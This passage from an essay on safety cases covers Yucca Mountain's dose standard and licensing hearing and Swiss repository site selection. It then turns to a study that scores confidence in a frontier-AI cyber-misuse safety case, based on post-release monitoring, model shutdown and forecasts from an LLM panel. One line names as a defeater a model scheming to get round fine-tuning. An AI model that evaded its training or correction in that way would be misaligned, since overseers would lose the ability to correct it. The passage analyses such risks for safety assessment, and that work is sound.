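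In response, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the annual limit of 15 millirems for the first 10,000 years and added one of 100 millirems for the rest of the million years. The NRC (2009) added the 100-millirem limit to its own rules. In the application it had submitted in June 2008, the department calculated that the mean annual dose would peak at about 0.24 millirems in the first period and about 2 millirems in the second, roughly 1/60 and 1/50 of the respective limits.

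These doses are for an imaginary person who lives about 18 kilometres south of the repository, above the most contaminated groundwater, and eats, drinks and grows food like rural people in the area today. The department had to allow for changes in geology, groundwater and climate, but had to assume that society, technology and human biology would stay as they are. The EPA fixed these assumptions by regulation because the Academy had found no scientific basis for predicting how people will live more than a few hundred years ahead. The top-level claim is therefore narrower than it sounds. The department had to show only how much radiation someone with present-day habits would receive in 500,000 years, not how much people will actually receive, so evidence about future societies could not be a defeater for the claim.

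### The four elements of reasonable expectation

The department had to give the NRC a "reasonable expectation" that the repository would stay within the limits after closure. NRC's *§ 63.304 Reasonable expectation* defines this to mean that the Commission, the appointed officials who head the agency, is satisfied on the full record that the repository will comply. The section also lists four characteristics of the standard.

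First, the standard requires less than absolute proof, because it is impossible for projections this long. This is a small concession, since regulators of oil platforms and aircraft do not ask for absolute proof either. In practice, it mainly means that opponents have to say where the model might be wrong, because pointing out that it could be wrong is not enough to win.

Second, it accounts for the "inherently greater uncertainties" of long-term projections. The Commission should not reject an application just because the calculated doses vary widely from one run of the model to the next. The rule does not specify how much uncertainty would be too much.

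The third element bars the department from leaving out an important parameter simply because it is difficult to quantify precisely. Volcanoes have erupted near Yucca Mountain in the geologically recent past, and nobody can say exactly how likely magma is to break into the tunnels. The department still had to estimate that likelihood and include the consequences. Without this requirement, an applicant could make a site look safer by leaving out the hazards it understood least.

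Fourth, the analysis must focus on the full range of "defensible and reasonable" values, not only extreme ones. Suppose modellers run the model 1,000 times, each time drawing values for factors such as rainfall and corrosion from the ranges they consider plausible. In 990 runs the dose is 1 millirem a year, and in the other ten it is 500. The mean is (990 × 1 + 10 × 500) / 1,000, or about 6 millirems, which is below the limit of 15. A regulator who looked only at the worst runs would reject the repository, but a typical run would not reveal the danger. The mean counts the bad runs in proportion to their probability, so a regulator who relies on it here knowingly accepts a 1 in 100 chance of a dose far above the limit.

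The mean therefore depends heavily on which values the modellers treat as defensible. If they set their ranges too narrowly, they miss the ten bad runs and the mean falls to 1 millirem. Many of Nevada's objections concerned the choice of ranges.

### Reasonable assurance

The NRC asks for "reasonable assurance" of safety before it licenses a reactor. Its Yucca Mountain rule uses the same phrase for the period before closure, while workers would still be handling the waste, but uses "reasonable expectation" for the period after. The change in wording suggests that the later standard is more lenient, and the EPA had described reasonable expectation as a more flexible alternative. Nevada complained to the appeals court that the new phrase was unlawfully vague. The NRC told the court that there was "no consequential difference" between the two phrases, which satisfied Nevada.

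In 2009 the Department of Energy tried to revive the difference between the two standards. It told the NRC's licensing boards that Nevada's objections failed because Nevada had not alleged that the application fell short of the more lenient one. At the oral argument, its lawyers conceded that both standards required the same level of proof, a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), and maintained only that the method of reaching the finding differed. The boards called this "a distinction without a difference" in NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2009). Nobody had specified how much more uncertainty the lower standard would allow, so the boards would have had to apply an undefined standard between reasonable assurance and no assurance.

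The Commission holds a reactor that will run for some decades and a repository that must last a million years to the same standard. One way to make sense of this is that the calculation includes uncertainty about the future dose as differences between the runs, and the Commission then needs the usual degree of confidence in the calculation. An expert can be fairly sure that the mean across the runs is below 100 millirems without having much idea what the actual dose will be. But the expert also has to be sure that the model includes the right processes, which is much harder for a period of 500,000 years than for the life of a reactor.

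### How opponents got a hearing

British inspectors accept an oil platform's safety case without a public hearing, but opponents of the Yucca Mountain repository had a right to a trial-like hearing before boards of three administrative judges.

To take part, opponents had to have a stake in the outcome, which the NRC took for granted for the host state and affected counties. They also had to put their relevant documents in a shared database, and file at least one admissible "contention", meaning a specific objection to the application. Each contention had to:

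- state a specific issue of law or fact;
- briefly explain its basis;
- fall within the scope of the hearing;
- bear on a finding that the NRC had to make;
- identify the facts or expert opinion behind it;
- show a genuine dispute with a particular part of the application, or identify something missing from it.

Parties could not use contentions to challenge the NRC's own rules. Nevada could argue that the department's model broke them, but not that 100 millirems was too much or that the imaginary resident should live closer to the mountain. The hearing could test whether the safety case met the acceptance criterion, but anyone who thought the criterion was wrong had to go to the agencies that wrote it, the courts or Congress.

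Twelve petitioners filed 318 contentions, 229 of them from Nevada. The department opposed all 318, and the NRC's staff, who also take part in such hearings, opposed most of Nevada's. The boards found 299 admissible in May 2009, according to a summary by Inyo County (2009), a California county that was one of the petitioners. The Las Vegas Sun reported that Nevada had lost only seven of its contentions and that the hearings could last three or four years.

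To have an objection admitted, a petitioner needed only enough facts or expert opinion to show that it might be valid. The burden of proof remained with the department, because the licensing process that the NRC (2003) described requires the applicant to demonstrate safety.

More than 100 of the contentions attacked the performance model. In several about volcanoes, Nevada and Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, disputed the department's model of the upper crust and the period over which it had assessed volcanic activity. The period matters because the estimated eruption rate can change a good deal depending on how far back geologists count. Even the NRC staff did not oppose a contention about how much water seeps into the mountain from the surface. Nevada also complained that the application left out a report by the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education that criticised the department's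 model of this seepage. Other contentions alleged that the department had omitted relevant processes or failed to consider alternative models that fitted the available data.

### Did opponents have to show that the flaws mattered?

The department argued that a flaw in the model mattered only if the petitioner showed that it could push the mean dose above the limit. The boards disagreed because, besides a low enough calculated dose, the NRC's rules required the department to justify its ranges of values and consider alternative models. A well-supported claim that it had not done so was therefore worth hearing, whatever the effect on the dose. In the language of defeaters, the department wanted its opponents to produce evidence against its conclusion, but the boards held that undercutting the evidence for it was enough.

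Nevada's experts swore that they could not have done what the department asked. Their objections concerned 19 broad aspects of the model, and because the model was nonlinear, the effect of one correction could depend on which others were made. Even if each aspect were either corrected or left alone, there would be 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, versions to run. The department answered that Nevada had the software and had received a tutorial. It could also have pointed out that Nevada was able to run the model once with all its corrections, but that run would not have settled the matter, because the boards might later accept only some of the objections, and two corrections can hide each other's effects.

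The department had a point, because the calculated doses were 50 or 60 times lower than the limits, and an error that only doubled the dose would not change the decision. But six errors that each doubled the dose would together multiply it by 64, which is enough to exceed either limit. At the hearing, the department could try to disprove the alleged flaws or show that they did not matter, individually or together. It was reasonable to leave this work to the department, which had built the model and was best placed to run it.

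Deciding each dispute on a preponderance of the evidence might have made small doubts harder to see. Suppose the case for the repository depended on ten independent facts, and the department showed that each was 60 per cent likely. It would win all ten disputes, but the chance that all ten facts were true would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. The real case was less fragile, because the margin was large enough that many of its assumptions could be wrong without putting the dose over the limit. Still, the boards had told petitioners to keep each contention to a single issue. That made the disputes easier to decide, but somebody would have had to work out what the separate decisions meant for the safety of the repository as a whole.

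### What a hearing can add to a review

A contested hearing addresses some of the worries about confirmation bias from the Nimrod case. Nevada had its own experts and a strong reason to look for faults. Through the shared database, it could also see documents that a reader of a safety case normally can't, because the parties had to disclose relevant documents that did not support their position. An opponent with access to the files may find failed checks that the author left out.

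The opponent's motives are a drawback as well as an advantage. Nevada wanted to stop the repository, so it had no reason to separate serious flaws from trivial ones if both were admissible. The judges would have had to separate them, at considerable expense.

The hearing also excluded some questions about the department's integrity and competence. Nevada alleged, with at least forty supporting documents, that the department had put its schedule ahead of safety, partly by setting an artificial deadline of June 2008 for the application. One of the boards agreed to hear this. On appeal, the commissioners voted 4–0 to uphold the boards' decisions and dismissed most of the staff's objections, but they rejected two Nevada contentions about the department's integrity and competence (NRC, *Commission Acts on High Level Waste Contention Appeals*, 2009). The carelessness behind the Nimrod's safety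 case suggests that such questions are relevant.

### The hearing stops

In 2010, under a new administration, the Department of Energy called the project "unworkable" and asked to withdraw its application, but it did not claim that the site was unsafe. The licensing board refused, ruling that Congress had required the application and the department could not drop it on its own authority. The commissioners split evenly over whether to overturn that decision. By then Congress had stopped providing money, and in September 2011 the board suspended the hearing without deciding any of the factual disputes about the model.

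Two years later the appeals court ordered the NRC to continue its review for as long as its remaining money lasted. The staff finished their safety evaluation, but the hearing did not resume. The volume on the period after closure appeared in October 2014. Dillon's *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says* (2014) reported that the staff found "with reasonable expectation" that the department had demonstrated compliance. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *NRC Report Finds Relevant Regulatory Requirements Satisfied* attributed this finding to the Commission and presented it as a vindication of the department, but the commissioners had made no such finding. The staff's conclusion is considerable evidence in the department's favour, since the staff had studied the application for years, but Nevada's experts never had the chance to challenge it before the judges.

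In January 2015 the staff completed the evaluation and recommended that the Commission not authorise construction yet, because the department had not secured the land and water rights it needed. The technical reviewers were satisfied with the safety case for the period after closure, but no one with the authority to decide had accepted or rejected it.

The application remains suspended in 2026, and Yucca Mountain is still the only permanent repository site designated in law (Bureaucracy Times, *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn’t*, 2026). In July the Trump administration selected five other states as candidates for storing the waste (Patteson, *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage*, 2026). Nevada's senators want to rule out Yucca Mountain permanently, and their bill fits the White House's plans (Portuondo, *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal*, 2026). The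 waste stays in pools and casks at 80 sites. The government has paid $12.2 billion in court judgments, according to Larson's *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (2026).

### Does the standard constrain a regulator?

Because the standard depends on whether the commissioners are "satisfied", it appears to give them wide discretion. A companion section of the rule, which FindLaw reproduces, lets them supplement the numbers with qualitative judgements, for instance about how diverse the repository's barriers are. Courts would rarely interfere, since the D.C. Circuit described itself as extremely deferential when an agency evaluates scientific data within its expertise. In the 2004 case, it let the NRC stop setting a minimum performance for each major part of a repository and judge the whole system instead, on the grounds that models had improved and that estimates for single parts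 had much the same uncertainties.

But the commissioners would have had to refuse the application if the department had calculated a mean dose of 20 millirems for the year 8000. They would also have had to refuse if the model had ignored volcanoes because eruptions are hard to predict, even if the calculated dose was tiny. Specific requirements would have forced both refusals, and the words "reasonable expectation" add little to them.

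The standard gives much less guidance when a model includes everything it should but qualified experts disagree about whether its values are defensible. Two conscientious commissions could read the same record and reach opposite decisions. The law then constrains them mainly through procedure, by requiring them to answer specific objections in public and give reasons that a court can review. An objection that officials must answer is harder to overlook than a hazard left open in a Nimrod file. How much this requirement would have mattered at Yucca Mountain is unknown, because the hearing stopped before any judge had to choose between the department's account of the volcanoes and Nevada's.

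## Swiss nuclear waste sites: ranking rival safety cases by fixed criteria

Unlike the NRC, which had only one site to judge at Yucca Mountain, Switzerland had to choose between several. Its government published the criteria in April 2008, before it had a list of candidates. The *Sectoral Plan for Deep Geological Repositories* (2008) sets them out. It comes from the Swiss Federal Office of Energy (SFOE), which runs the procedure.

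Nagra, which the nuclear power station operators and the federal government set up in 1972 to manage radioactive waste, investigates the sites and proposes which ones to keep. The Swiss Federal Nuclear Safety Inspectorate (ENSI) reviews Nagra's reasoning, and the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, decides at the end of each stage. Nagra writes the analysis for every candidate, and no site had an advocate whose job was to show that it was the best.

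### Three stages and thirteen criteria

In the first stage, Nagra searched the whole country for suitable rock and proposed six areas. All six could take low- and intermediate-level waste, and three could also take high-level waste, which is mostly spent fuel and has to stay isolated for about a million years. In the second stage, Nagra had to narrow the list to at least two areas for each type of waste. In the third, it had to investigate the remaining areas in depth, choose one, and apply for a general licence.

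The same 13 criteria apply throughout, in four groups:

- Properties of the rock: how much suitable rock there is, how well it keeps water from moving, whether its chemistry holds radioactive material back, and what cracks or other pathways run through it.
- Long-term stability: how stable the rock is, how well it is protected from erosion, how it would react to heat and gas from the waste, and whether people might one day drill there for minerals or hot water.
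- Reliability of the geological findings: how easily geologists can measure the rock, map its structure and predict its future.
- Engineering suitability: the strength of the rock, and access and drainage for the tunnels.

Nagra divides each criterion into indicators and grades each site on them, on a scale such as "very favourable", "favourable" and "less favourable". It averages the indicator grades to get a grade for each criterion, the criterion grades to get a grade for each group of criteria, and the group grades to get an overall grade. An area needed an overall grade of at least "limited suitability" to pass the first stage. In the second stage, a grade below "suitable" was a reason to set it aside.

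### The minimum standard and the comparison

Every site must first meet a minimum standard. The repository must not expose anyone to more than 0.1 millisieverts (10 millirems) of radiation a year. This limit is two-thirds of the Yucca Mountain limit for the first 10,000 years and a tenth of the Yucca Mountain limit for later periods. A site that fails this standard is excluded, however good it is otherwise.

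The second stage then compared the sites that passed. Nagra calculated each site's peak dose if the repository behaved as expected. It then used the regulator's standard procedure to repeat the calculation with less favourable assumptions, such as water flowing faster or containers failing earlier. Each site's dose range ran from the expected peak to the highest peak from these variations. Sites whose whole range was below 0.01 millisieverts counted as equally safe. A site whose range extended higher stayed in only if its range overlapped with that of the site with the lowest expected peak.

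Suppose four sites have these dose ranges, in millisieverts a year: A 0.001–0.005, B 0.004–0.03, C 0.02–0.06 and D 0.05–0.2. D fails the minimum standard. C meets it but is excluded in the comparison with A, because its range goes above 0.01 and does not overlap with A's. B stays because its range overlaps with A's. If geologists knew less about A, and its range were 0.001–0.025, C would stay too. Under this rule, uncertainty about the best site keeps rival sites under consideration. The SFOE chose the rule so that nobody would exclude a site because of dose differences that only reflect gaps in the data.

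A site that passed this comparison could still lose on the 13 criteria, but only if Nagra found a clear disadvantage compared with other sites. The evidence had to be robust, meaning that the finding would hold despite uncertainties in the data.

Nagra did not have to find the best site until the third stage. The overall aim of Germany's procedure, by contrast, is the "best possible safety", according to Navarro, Frieling and colleagues in *Abschlussbericht des Forschungsprojektes METIENS*.

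### Safety before cost

Cost, land use and effects on the local economy can decide between sites only if the sites are comparable in safety. A clearly less safe site loses to its rival even if it would save two billion francs and is well within the dose limit. Under this rule, unlike the British ALARP test, no saving can justify choosing a clearly less safe site.

A rule like this needs a margin within which sites count as equally safe. Otherwise a site with a dose of 0.0010 millisieverts would always beat one with 0.0011, however much more it cost. The 0.01 threshold and the overlap rule provide that margin for doses. Comparing sites two at a time can give inconsistent results. If A's range overlaps with B's and B's with C's, but A's and C's do not overlap, then A equals B and B equals C, but A beats C. The plan avoids this by comparing every site with the same one. The 13 criteria have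 no numerical margin, so Nagra and ENSI have to judge which disadvantages are clear.

### How a ranking can change

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the way planners combine the grades. Three sites meet the minimum standard, and planners grade each from 1 to 5 (best) on three criteria.

| Site | Rock barrier | Protection from erosion | Ease of construction | Average, equal weights | Average, construction weighted 60% |
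|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Middle | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Deep | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

With equal weights, Deep comes first and Shallow last. If construction counts for 60 per cent and the other two criteria for 20 per cent each, the order reverses, even though the grades have not changed.

Uncertainty can also change the order. Suppose the weights are equal again, but geologists have drilled so few boreholes at Deep that its grade for the rock barrier could be anything from 2 to 5. Cautious planners might use the lowest plausible grade. Deep's average is then (2 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 3.0, and it falls from first to last, though nobody has found anything wrong with the rock. If more drilling confirms the 5, Deep is first again. To fix a ranking in advance, planners therefore have to decide on the weights and how they will treat uncertainty, as well as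 the criteria.

Averaging can also introduce weights that nobody chose. If all of Nagra's averages are simple, each of the four groups counts for a quarter of the overall grade. Erosion then counts for a sixteenth, because its group has four criteria, and tunnel access and drainage counts for an eighth, because its group has two. This gives tunnel access and drainage twice the weight of erosion, which seems hard to justify over a million years.

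### Nördlich Lägern is set aside

The three areas that could take high-level waste were Jura Ost, Nördlich Lägern and Zürich Nordost, all in northern Switzerland. Each has a layer of Opalinus Clay 100 to 120 metres thick. This rock lets very little water through and can seal its own cracks. The areas differed mainly in depth. A repository would be about 500 metres down at Jura Ost, 700 at Zürich Nordost and 900 at Nördlich Lägern.

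In January 2015, Nagra proposed continuing with only Jura Ost and Zürich Nordost. It regarded a depth of more than 700 metres for high-level waste, or 600 for other waste, as a clear disadvantage for construction. It also thought Nördlich Lägern had too little usable space underground, partly because the north might contain a disturbed zone of rock. Nagra claimed that building at 900 metres had disadvantages compared with 700, but not that the site was unsafe.

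ENSI asked Nagra for more documents in September 2015 (Nagra, *Statement on the SFOE media conference of 9th September 2015*, 2015). The request concerned only one of 40 indicators (Nagra, *ENSI call for additional information*), but the outcome for Nördlich Lägern depended on it. Nagra replied in August 2016 that a deeper repository had no safety advantages (World Nuclear News, *Third Swiss region to be included in repository studies*), and it stood by its proposal.

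ENSI rejected the proposal in its full review of 18 April 2017, the *Sicherheitstechnisches Gutachten* (2017). It had checked Nagra's dose calculations with its own and agreed that all six areas met the limit. It also agreed that all six deserved the overall grade "suitable". Neither the doses nor the grades were a reason to drop any area, so the decision depended on whether Nagra had shown clear disadvantages. ENSI accepted that Nagra had shown them for the other three areas, Südranden, Jura-Südfuss and Wellenberg, but not for Nördlich Lägern.

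Nagra had made mostly pessimistic assumptions about the strength of the rock and had little data from the site itself. ENSI thought this was good enough to show that a repository could be built at each site, but not to show that one site was worse. Pessimism does no harm when judging whether a site passes, because a tunnel that would hold in weaker rock than engineers expect will also hold in the real rock. But it can distort a comparison between safety cases, because assuming weak rock penalises a deep site, where the pressure on the tunnels is greater, more than a shallow one. The assumption can therefore create a difference between the sites that would not exist in the real rock.

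ENSI similarly said of the space underground that the disturbed zone might exist, but the data did not prove it. These are undercutting objections. ENSI had no evidence that Nördlich Lägern was the better site, but needed none because Nagra had to justify dropping it. The government's Nuclear Safety Commission and the cantons' experts also found Nagra's argument too weak, and at the end of 2018 the Federal Council kept all three areas in the process.

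### What changed the order

Nagra had already begun preparing in late 2015 to investigate Nördlich Lägern, in case ENSI insisted. It surveyed all three areas with three-dimensional seismics, which uses echoes to map underground layers and faults. It also drilled nine boreholes, mostly about 1,000 metres deep, and laboratories in several countries analysed more than 4,000 samples. On 12 September 2022, Nagra announced that it had chosen Nördlich Lägern.

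It explains why in Nagra's *Rahmenbewilligungsgesuch für das geologische Tiefenlager* (2025), the report on the choice of site that accompanies its licence application. The main differences it found were these:

| | Jura Ost | Nördlich Lägern | Zürich Nordost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickness of the rock that contains the waste | 200–260 m | 290–380 m | 260–300 m |
| Groundwater | more closely linked to water near the surface | oldest and most stagnant | more contact with younger water in the north-west |
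| Faults visible in the seismic survey | clear signs of compression in the west and centre | almost none | present at all relevant levels |
| Protection from erosion | sensitive to changes in the local landscape | largest margin | very good, smaller margin |

Old water trapped in the pores of the clay is particularly useful evidence because it records how the rock has behaved. If water has hardly moved through the rock for a very long time, radioactive material dissolved in water will probably move very slowly too. The boreholes also showed that the aquifer beneath the clay at Nördlich Lägern is limited to scattered channels of sandstone. Where there is no channel, the rock that contains the waste is about 400 metres thick.

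These findings gave Nördlich Lägern new advantages, but Nagra also had to deal with its old objection to the site's depth. According to Nagra's *Why Nördlich Lägern?*, new measurements of rock strength showed no difference between the sites that mattered for construction. Nagra's *Why Nördlich Lägern after all?* adds a second reason, Nagra's decision to line the tunnels with prefabricated concrete segments, which make it easier to build at great depth. Nagra now calls its earlier assessment "too cautious" and says that ENSI's objection "proved to be justified".

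Nagra used to treat depth as a disadvantage and now treats it as an advantage. It argues that erosion would take longer to reach a repository at 900 metres, and that the higher natural pressure there would counteract the pressure of gas from corroding metal. In 2016 it denied that greater depth made the repository safer. The site was no deeper in 2022, and the 2008 criteria already described considerable depth as favourable against erosion. Nagra therefore probably changed its view partly because it weighed a known fact differently, though it also had new data on groundwater and faults.

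If ENSI had accepted the 2015 proposal, Switzerland would probably have put in reserve the site that Nagra now considers safest, because of a problem that better data and a different tunnel lining removed. The loss would have been limited, because all three sites meet the dose limit by a wide margin. Nagra takes the episode as proof that the selection process works. It is good evidence that an outside reviewer can catch a badly supported exclusion, but weaker evidence about the three areas that ENSI agreed to drop, because Nagra did not go on to investigate them in the same depth.

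### Did the criteria decide the matter?

In the third stage, ENSI required a "positive choice", so Nagra had to show which site was best instead of looking for reasons to drop sites. Nagra used the same basic repository design at all three sites so that it would compare the rocks and not the designs. It compared the sites using safety analyses for provisional repositories, and prepared the full safety case for a licence only for the site it chose.

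The finalists' grades were nearly all "favourable" or "very favourable", and their calculated doses were all far below 0.1 millisieverts, so the ordinary grading could not separate them. Nagra therefore also ranked the sites by safety margin on each criterion, and compared them two at a time by counting strengths and weaknesses. Nördlich Lägern came first, alone or tied, on 11 of the 13 criteria. It was the only winner on five for high-level waste and four for the other waste, and it also won the paired comparison.

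By Nagra's own account, the sites are equivalent when measured against the dose limit, but it is still reasonable to prefer thicker rock and fewer faults. The calculated doses, though all tiny, come from a model that may be wrong, and these features would help if water moved faster than the model predicts. This is the best reply to the objection that Nagra went looking for a difference between equally safe sites, when cost or the wishes of local people could have decided between them. But ranks do not show how large an advantage is. A site comes first whether its margin is one metre or a hundred, so a reader learns little from "first on 11 criteria" about how much safer Nördlich Lägern is.

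The count also makes the evidence look more varied than it is. *Why Nördlich Lägern?* has a slightly different tally, with seven criteria favouring the site and six equal. The old porewater supports two of the seven (the barrier against water and the predictability of long-term changes), and depth supports another two (erosion and the effects of heat and gas). The other three concern how simple and undisturbed the rock is. If geologists had misjudged the porewater's age, Nördlich Lägern would lose support on two criteria at once. The SFOE acknowledged in 2008 that the criteria depend on one another and wanted planners to judge them together, which is a good reason not to rely on a count.

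Hidden weights are less of a problem here than in the invented example. When one site is at least as good as its rivals on every criterion and better on some, it wins whatever the weights are. Nördlich Lägern falls just short of this in the 2025 report, because it is not first on two of the 13 criteria. Someone could in principle still prefer another site, but only by giving those two criteria a lot of weight.

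The rules were also only partly fixed in advance. The criteria date from 2008, and ENSI published its method for the second stage in January 2013, two years before Nagra's proposal. But Nagra itself chose the depth limits of 600 and 700 metres, and ENSI found the grading scale based on them neither comprehensible nor robust. In the third stage, Nagra adapted its procedure to what it had learned about the sites, which left it some freedom to choose a method that suited a result it already expected. There is little sign that this mattered, because the ranking and the paired comparison agree and most of the criteria point the same way. If the ranking had been closer, ENSI would have had good reason to make Nagra fix its exact method before the drilling began.

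A ranking can also favour the site that has been studied most. Zürich Nordost had a three-dimensional seismic survey in 1997, nearly 20 years before the other two sites, and part of the problem with assessing Nördlich Lägern in 2015 was a lack of data from the site itself. Nagra dealt with this in the third stage by investigating all three areas and processing the data in comparable ways, and the site with the early survey was not chosen. The criteria still favour rock that is easy to investigate. That is defensible because simple geology leaves less room for unpleasant surprises, but a site should not get the same credit merely for having been drilled more.

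### The licence application

Nagra has applied for a general licence to build one repository for all types of waste at Nördlich Lägern. The SFOE leads the procedure, and the federal reviewers include ENSI and the Nuclear Safety Commission, according to Nagra (2024). The cantons and the neighbouring German district of Waldshut also review the application. Nagra is publishing its answers to the reviewers' questions in a working report in its 2026 series. If the Federal Council grants the licence, parliament has to approve it, and voters can then demand a referendum. Nagra expects any such vote around 2031, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nagra publishes license applications for Swiss geologic repository*.

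ENSI therefore has to judge both whether the repository would be safe enough and whether Nagra has justified its choice of site. The application could fail because of a weak safety case, even if Nagra compared the sites well. It could also fail on the choice of site, because a strong safety case for Nördlich Lägern would not show that Nagra was right to prefer it to Zürich Nordost.

The rules also allow for a wrong choice. The general licence must specify conditions under which Nagra must give up a planned disposal area, covering the extent of suitable rock, the movement of groundwater and the age of the deep groundwater. Nagra then has to dig to the planned depth to check whether those conditions are met. Jura Ost and Zürich Nordost remain in reserve until the repository has an operating licence, so the government can return to them if the rock at Nördlich Lägern turns out worse than expected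 from the boreholes.

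## A cyber-misuse safety case: trying to score confidence

Nagra compared its sites on 13 published criteria and then had to judge what the results meant overall. A single score would be simpler. If assessors could estimate the probability that a safety case's top-level claim is true, a regulator could set a pass mark and rank rival cases by score. Engineers call this probability "confidence". It is a degree of belief based on the argument and the evidence, so two careful assessors may give different figures for the same case.

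In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate such a score for part of an inability argument about AI-assisted cyberattacks. They used Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method, because it was recent and detailed and included formulas for combining probabilities. They knew that many engineers distrust such formulas. In an interview study they cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and one had a positive view.

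### The seven-day claim

The argument comes from a published template whose top-level claim is that deploying the model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Half of it deals with conventional attacks, for which a developer can test the model. The other half deals with novel attacks, and it relies on monitoring after release because nobody can test for attacks they can't yet describe. Barrett and colleagues filled in this half with hypothetical details, in which the developer takes the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack and the attack does no more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

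They scored the argument for the seven-day limit, which has three sub-claims:

- Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting one.
- The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

Each sub-claim rests on a piece of evidence and on a side-claim that the evidence is relevant and trustworthy. The three steps already add up to seven days, so a further side-claim states that no time is lost between them. Assessors therefore have seven components to judge.

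The fragment also contains two defeaters. The first is that past attackers, working without AI, launched novel attacks that went unnoticed for many weeks, which is a reason to think the first sub-claim is false. The third sub-claim rests on a successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure, and the second defeater undercuts that evidence. It supposes there is evidence that managers ignore such procedures when under pressure to keep a system online, in which case a successful test would be a poor guide to a real emergency.

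Barrett and colleagues thought the defeater about detection would probably stand, in which case the argument fails and there is no confidence to score. To continue the exercise, they assumed that only a minor doubt about the speed of detection remained. But Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess the risk of any doubt left in place, however minor, and nobody can estimate the damage from a kind of attack that nobody has imagined. They suspected that this problem would recur across frontier AI and suggested putting more weight on resilience, though developers would then have to argue that the resilience was sufficient.

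### Fifty copies of one model

Some of the probabilities to be combined follow directly from a test result, but others, such as the chance that executives will shut down a profitable model, are forecasts. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. Each copy played one of 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The process ended when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less between rounds.

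They first tried the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened, but it also tended to give less extreme answers. A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. If 40 of the 100 events happened, someone who answered "40 per cent" every time would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

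The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters from the template were to stand. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent. The exception, at 19 per cent, was the possibility that a model would scheme to get round fine-tuning, a form of additional training. When the team ran the whole procedure ten times, the estimates for each defeater had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a merit because it makes the figures reproducible. But copies of one model share the same training and probably many of the same mistakes, so their estimates can be consistent and still wrong.

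### Combining the doubts

To show how the formulas work, Barrett and colleagues simply assumed a probability for each of the seven components:

| Step | Evidence supports the sub-claim | Side-claim holds |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Revision | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Removal | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| No delay between steps | – | 0.8 |

The product method multiplies all seven, which is correct if they are independent:

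0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Confidence in the seven-day limit is therefore only 17 per cent, although none of the components is below 60.

The sum-of-doubts method is more cautious. The doubt about a component is one minus its probability, and here the doubts add up to 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. Subtracting this from one gives −0.5, which counts as zero. The result is a minimum that holds however the components depend on one another. If the doubts total one or less, actual confidence equals the minimum only when no two components ever fail together.

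Barrett and colleagues then calculated the confidence, p, that assessors would need in each of the seven components, if it were the same for all, to reach 95 per cent overall. Under the product method, p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 0.9927. Under the sum of doubts, 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p is about 0.9929. Both round to 99.3 per cent, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure that executives will obey a shutdown procedure.

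A complete safety case has many more components. With fifty, both methods require about 99.9 per cent confidence in each, or a doubt of one in a thousand. At 99.3 per cent each, overall confidence would be only about 70 per cent under the product method and 65 per cent under the sum of doubts.

### What 95 per cent confidence leaves open

Even 95 per cent may be too low, depending on the claim. Many safety claims themselves include a probability. For example, a developer might be 95 per cent confident that the chance of a disaster is at most 1 in 10,000. A decision-maker needs to know what the two figures mean together.

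Suppose assessors have confidence 1 − *x* that the chance of failure is at most *y*. If the claim is true, the chance of failure is at most *y*. If it is false, which has probability *x*, the claim sets no limit on the danger, and the most cautious assumption is that the system will certainly fail. The overall chance of failure is then at most

(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

For *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.0001, the bound is 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005 = 0.050095, or about 5 per cent. That is about 500 times the chance in the developer's claim, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the argument. A stronger claim would hardly help, since the bound would still be 5 per cent if *y* were zero. Raising confidence in the argument to 99.9 per cent would cut the bound to about 0.11 per cent.

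The developer of the model that anyone could use with a free account claimed that the yearly chance of catastrophe was no more than one in ten million. With 95 per cent confidence in that claim and no other information, the upper bound on that chance is again about 5 per cent a year.

This also affects comparisons between cases. A case that claims a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure with 99 per cent confidence has a bound of about 1.1 per cent. On this measure, it beats the case that claims 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, although its claim is ten times weaker. Barrett and colleagues say developers face a choice between making a strong claim with less confidence and a weaker claim with more. A regulator who ranked cases only by confidence, or only by the strength of their claims, would overlook this trade-off.

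The bound is very pessimistic, because a system may be fairly safe even if its safety case is wrong. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) gives a more general formula that includes the assessors' estimate of the risk if the argument is wrong. If that risk is 1 in 100, the overall risk in the first example is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 0.0006, which is only six times the claimed figure. But the assessors need grounds for the 1 in 100 estimate that do not depend on the argument itself.

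### More detail, lower score

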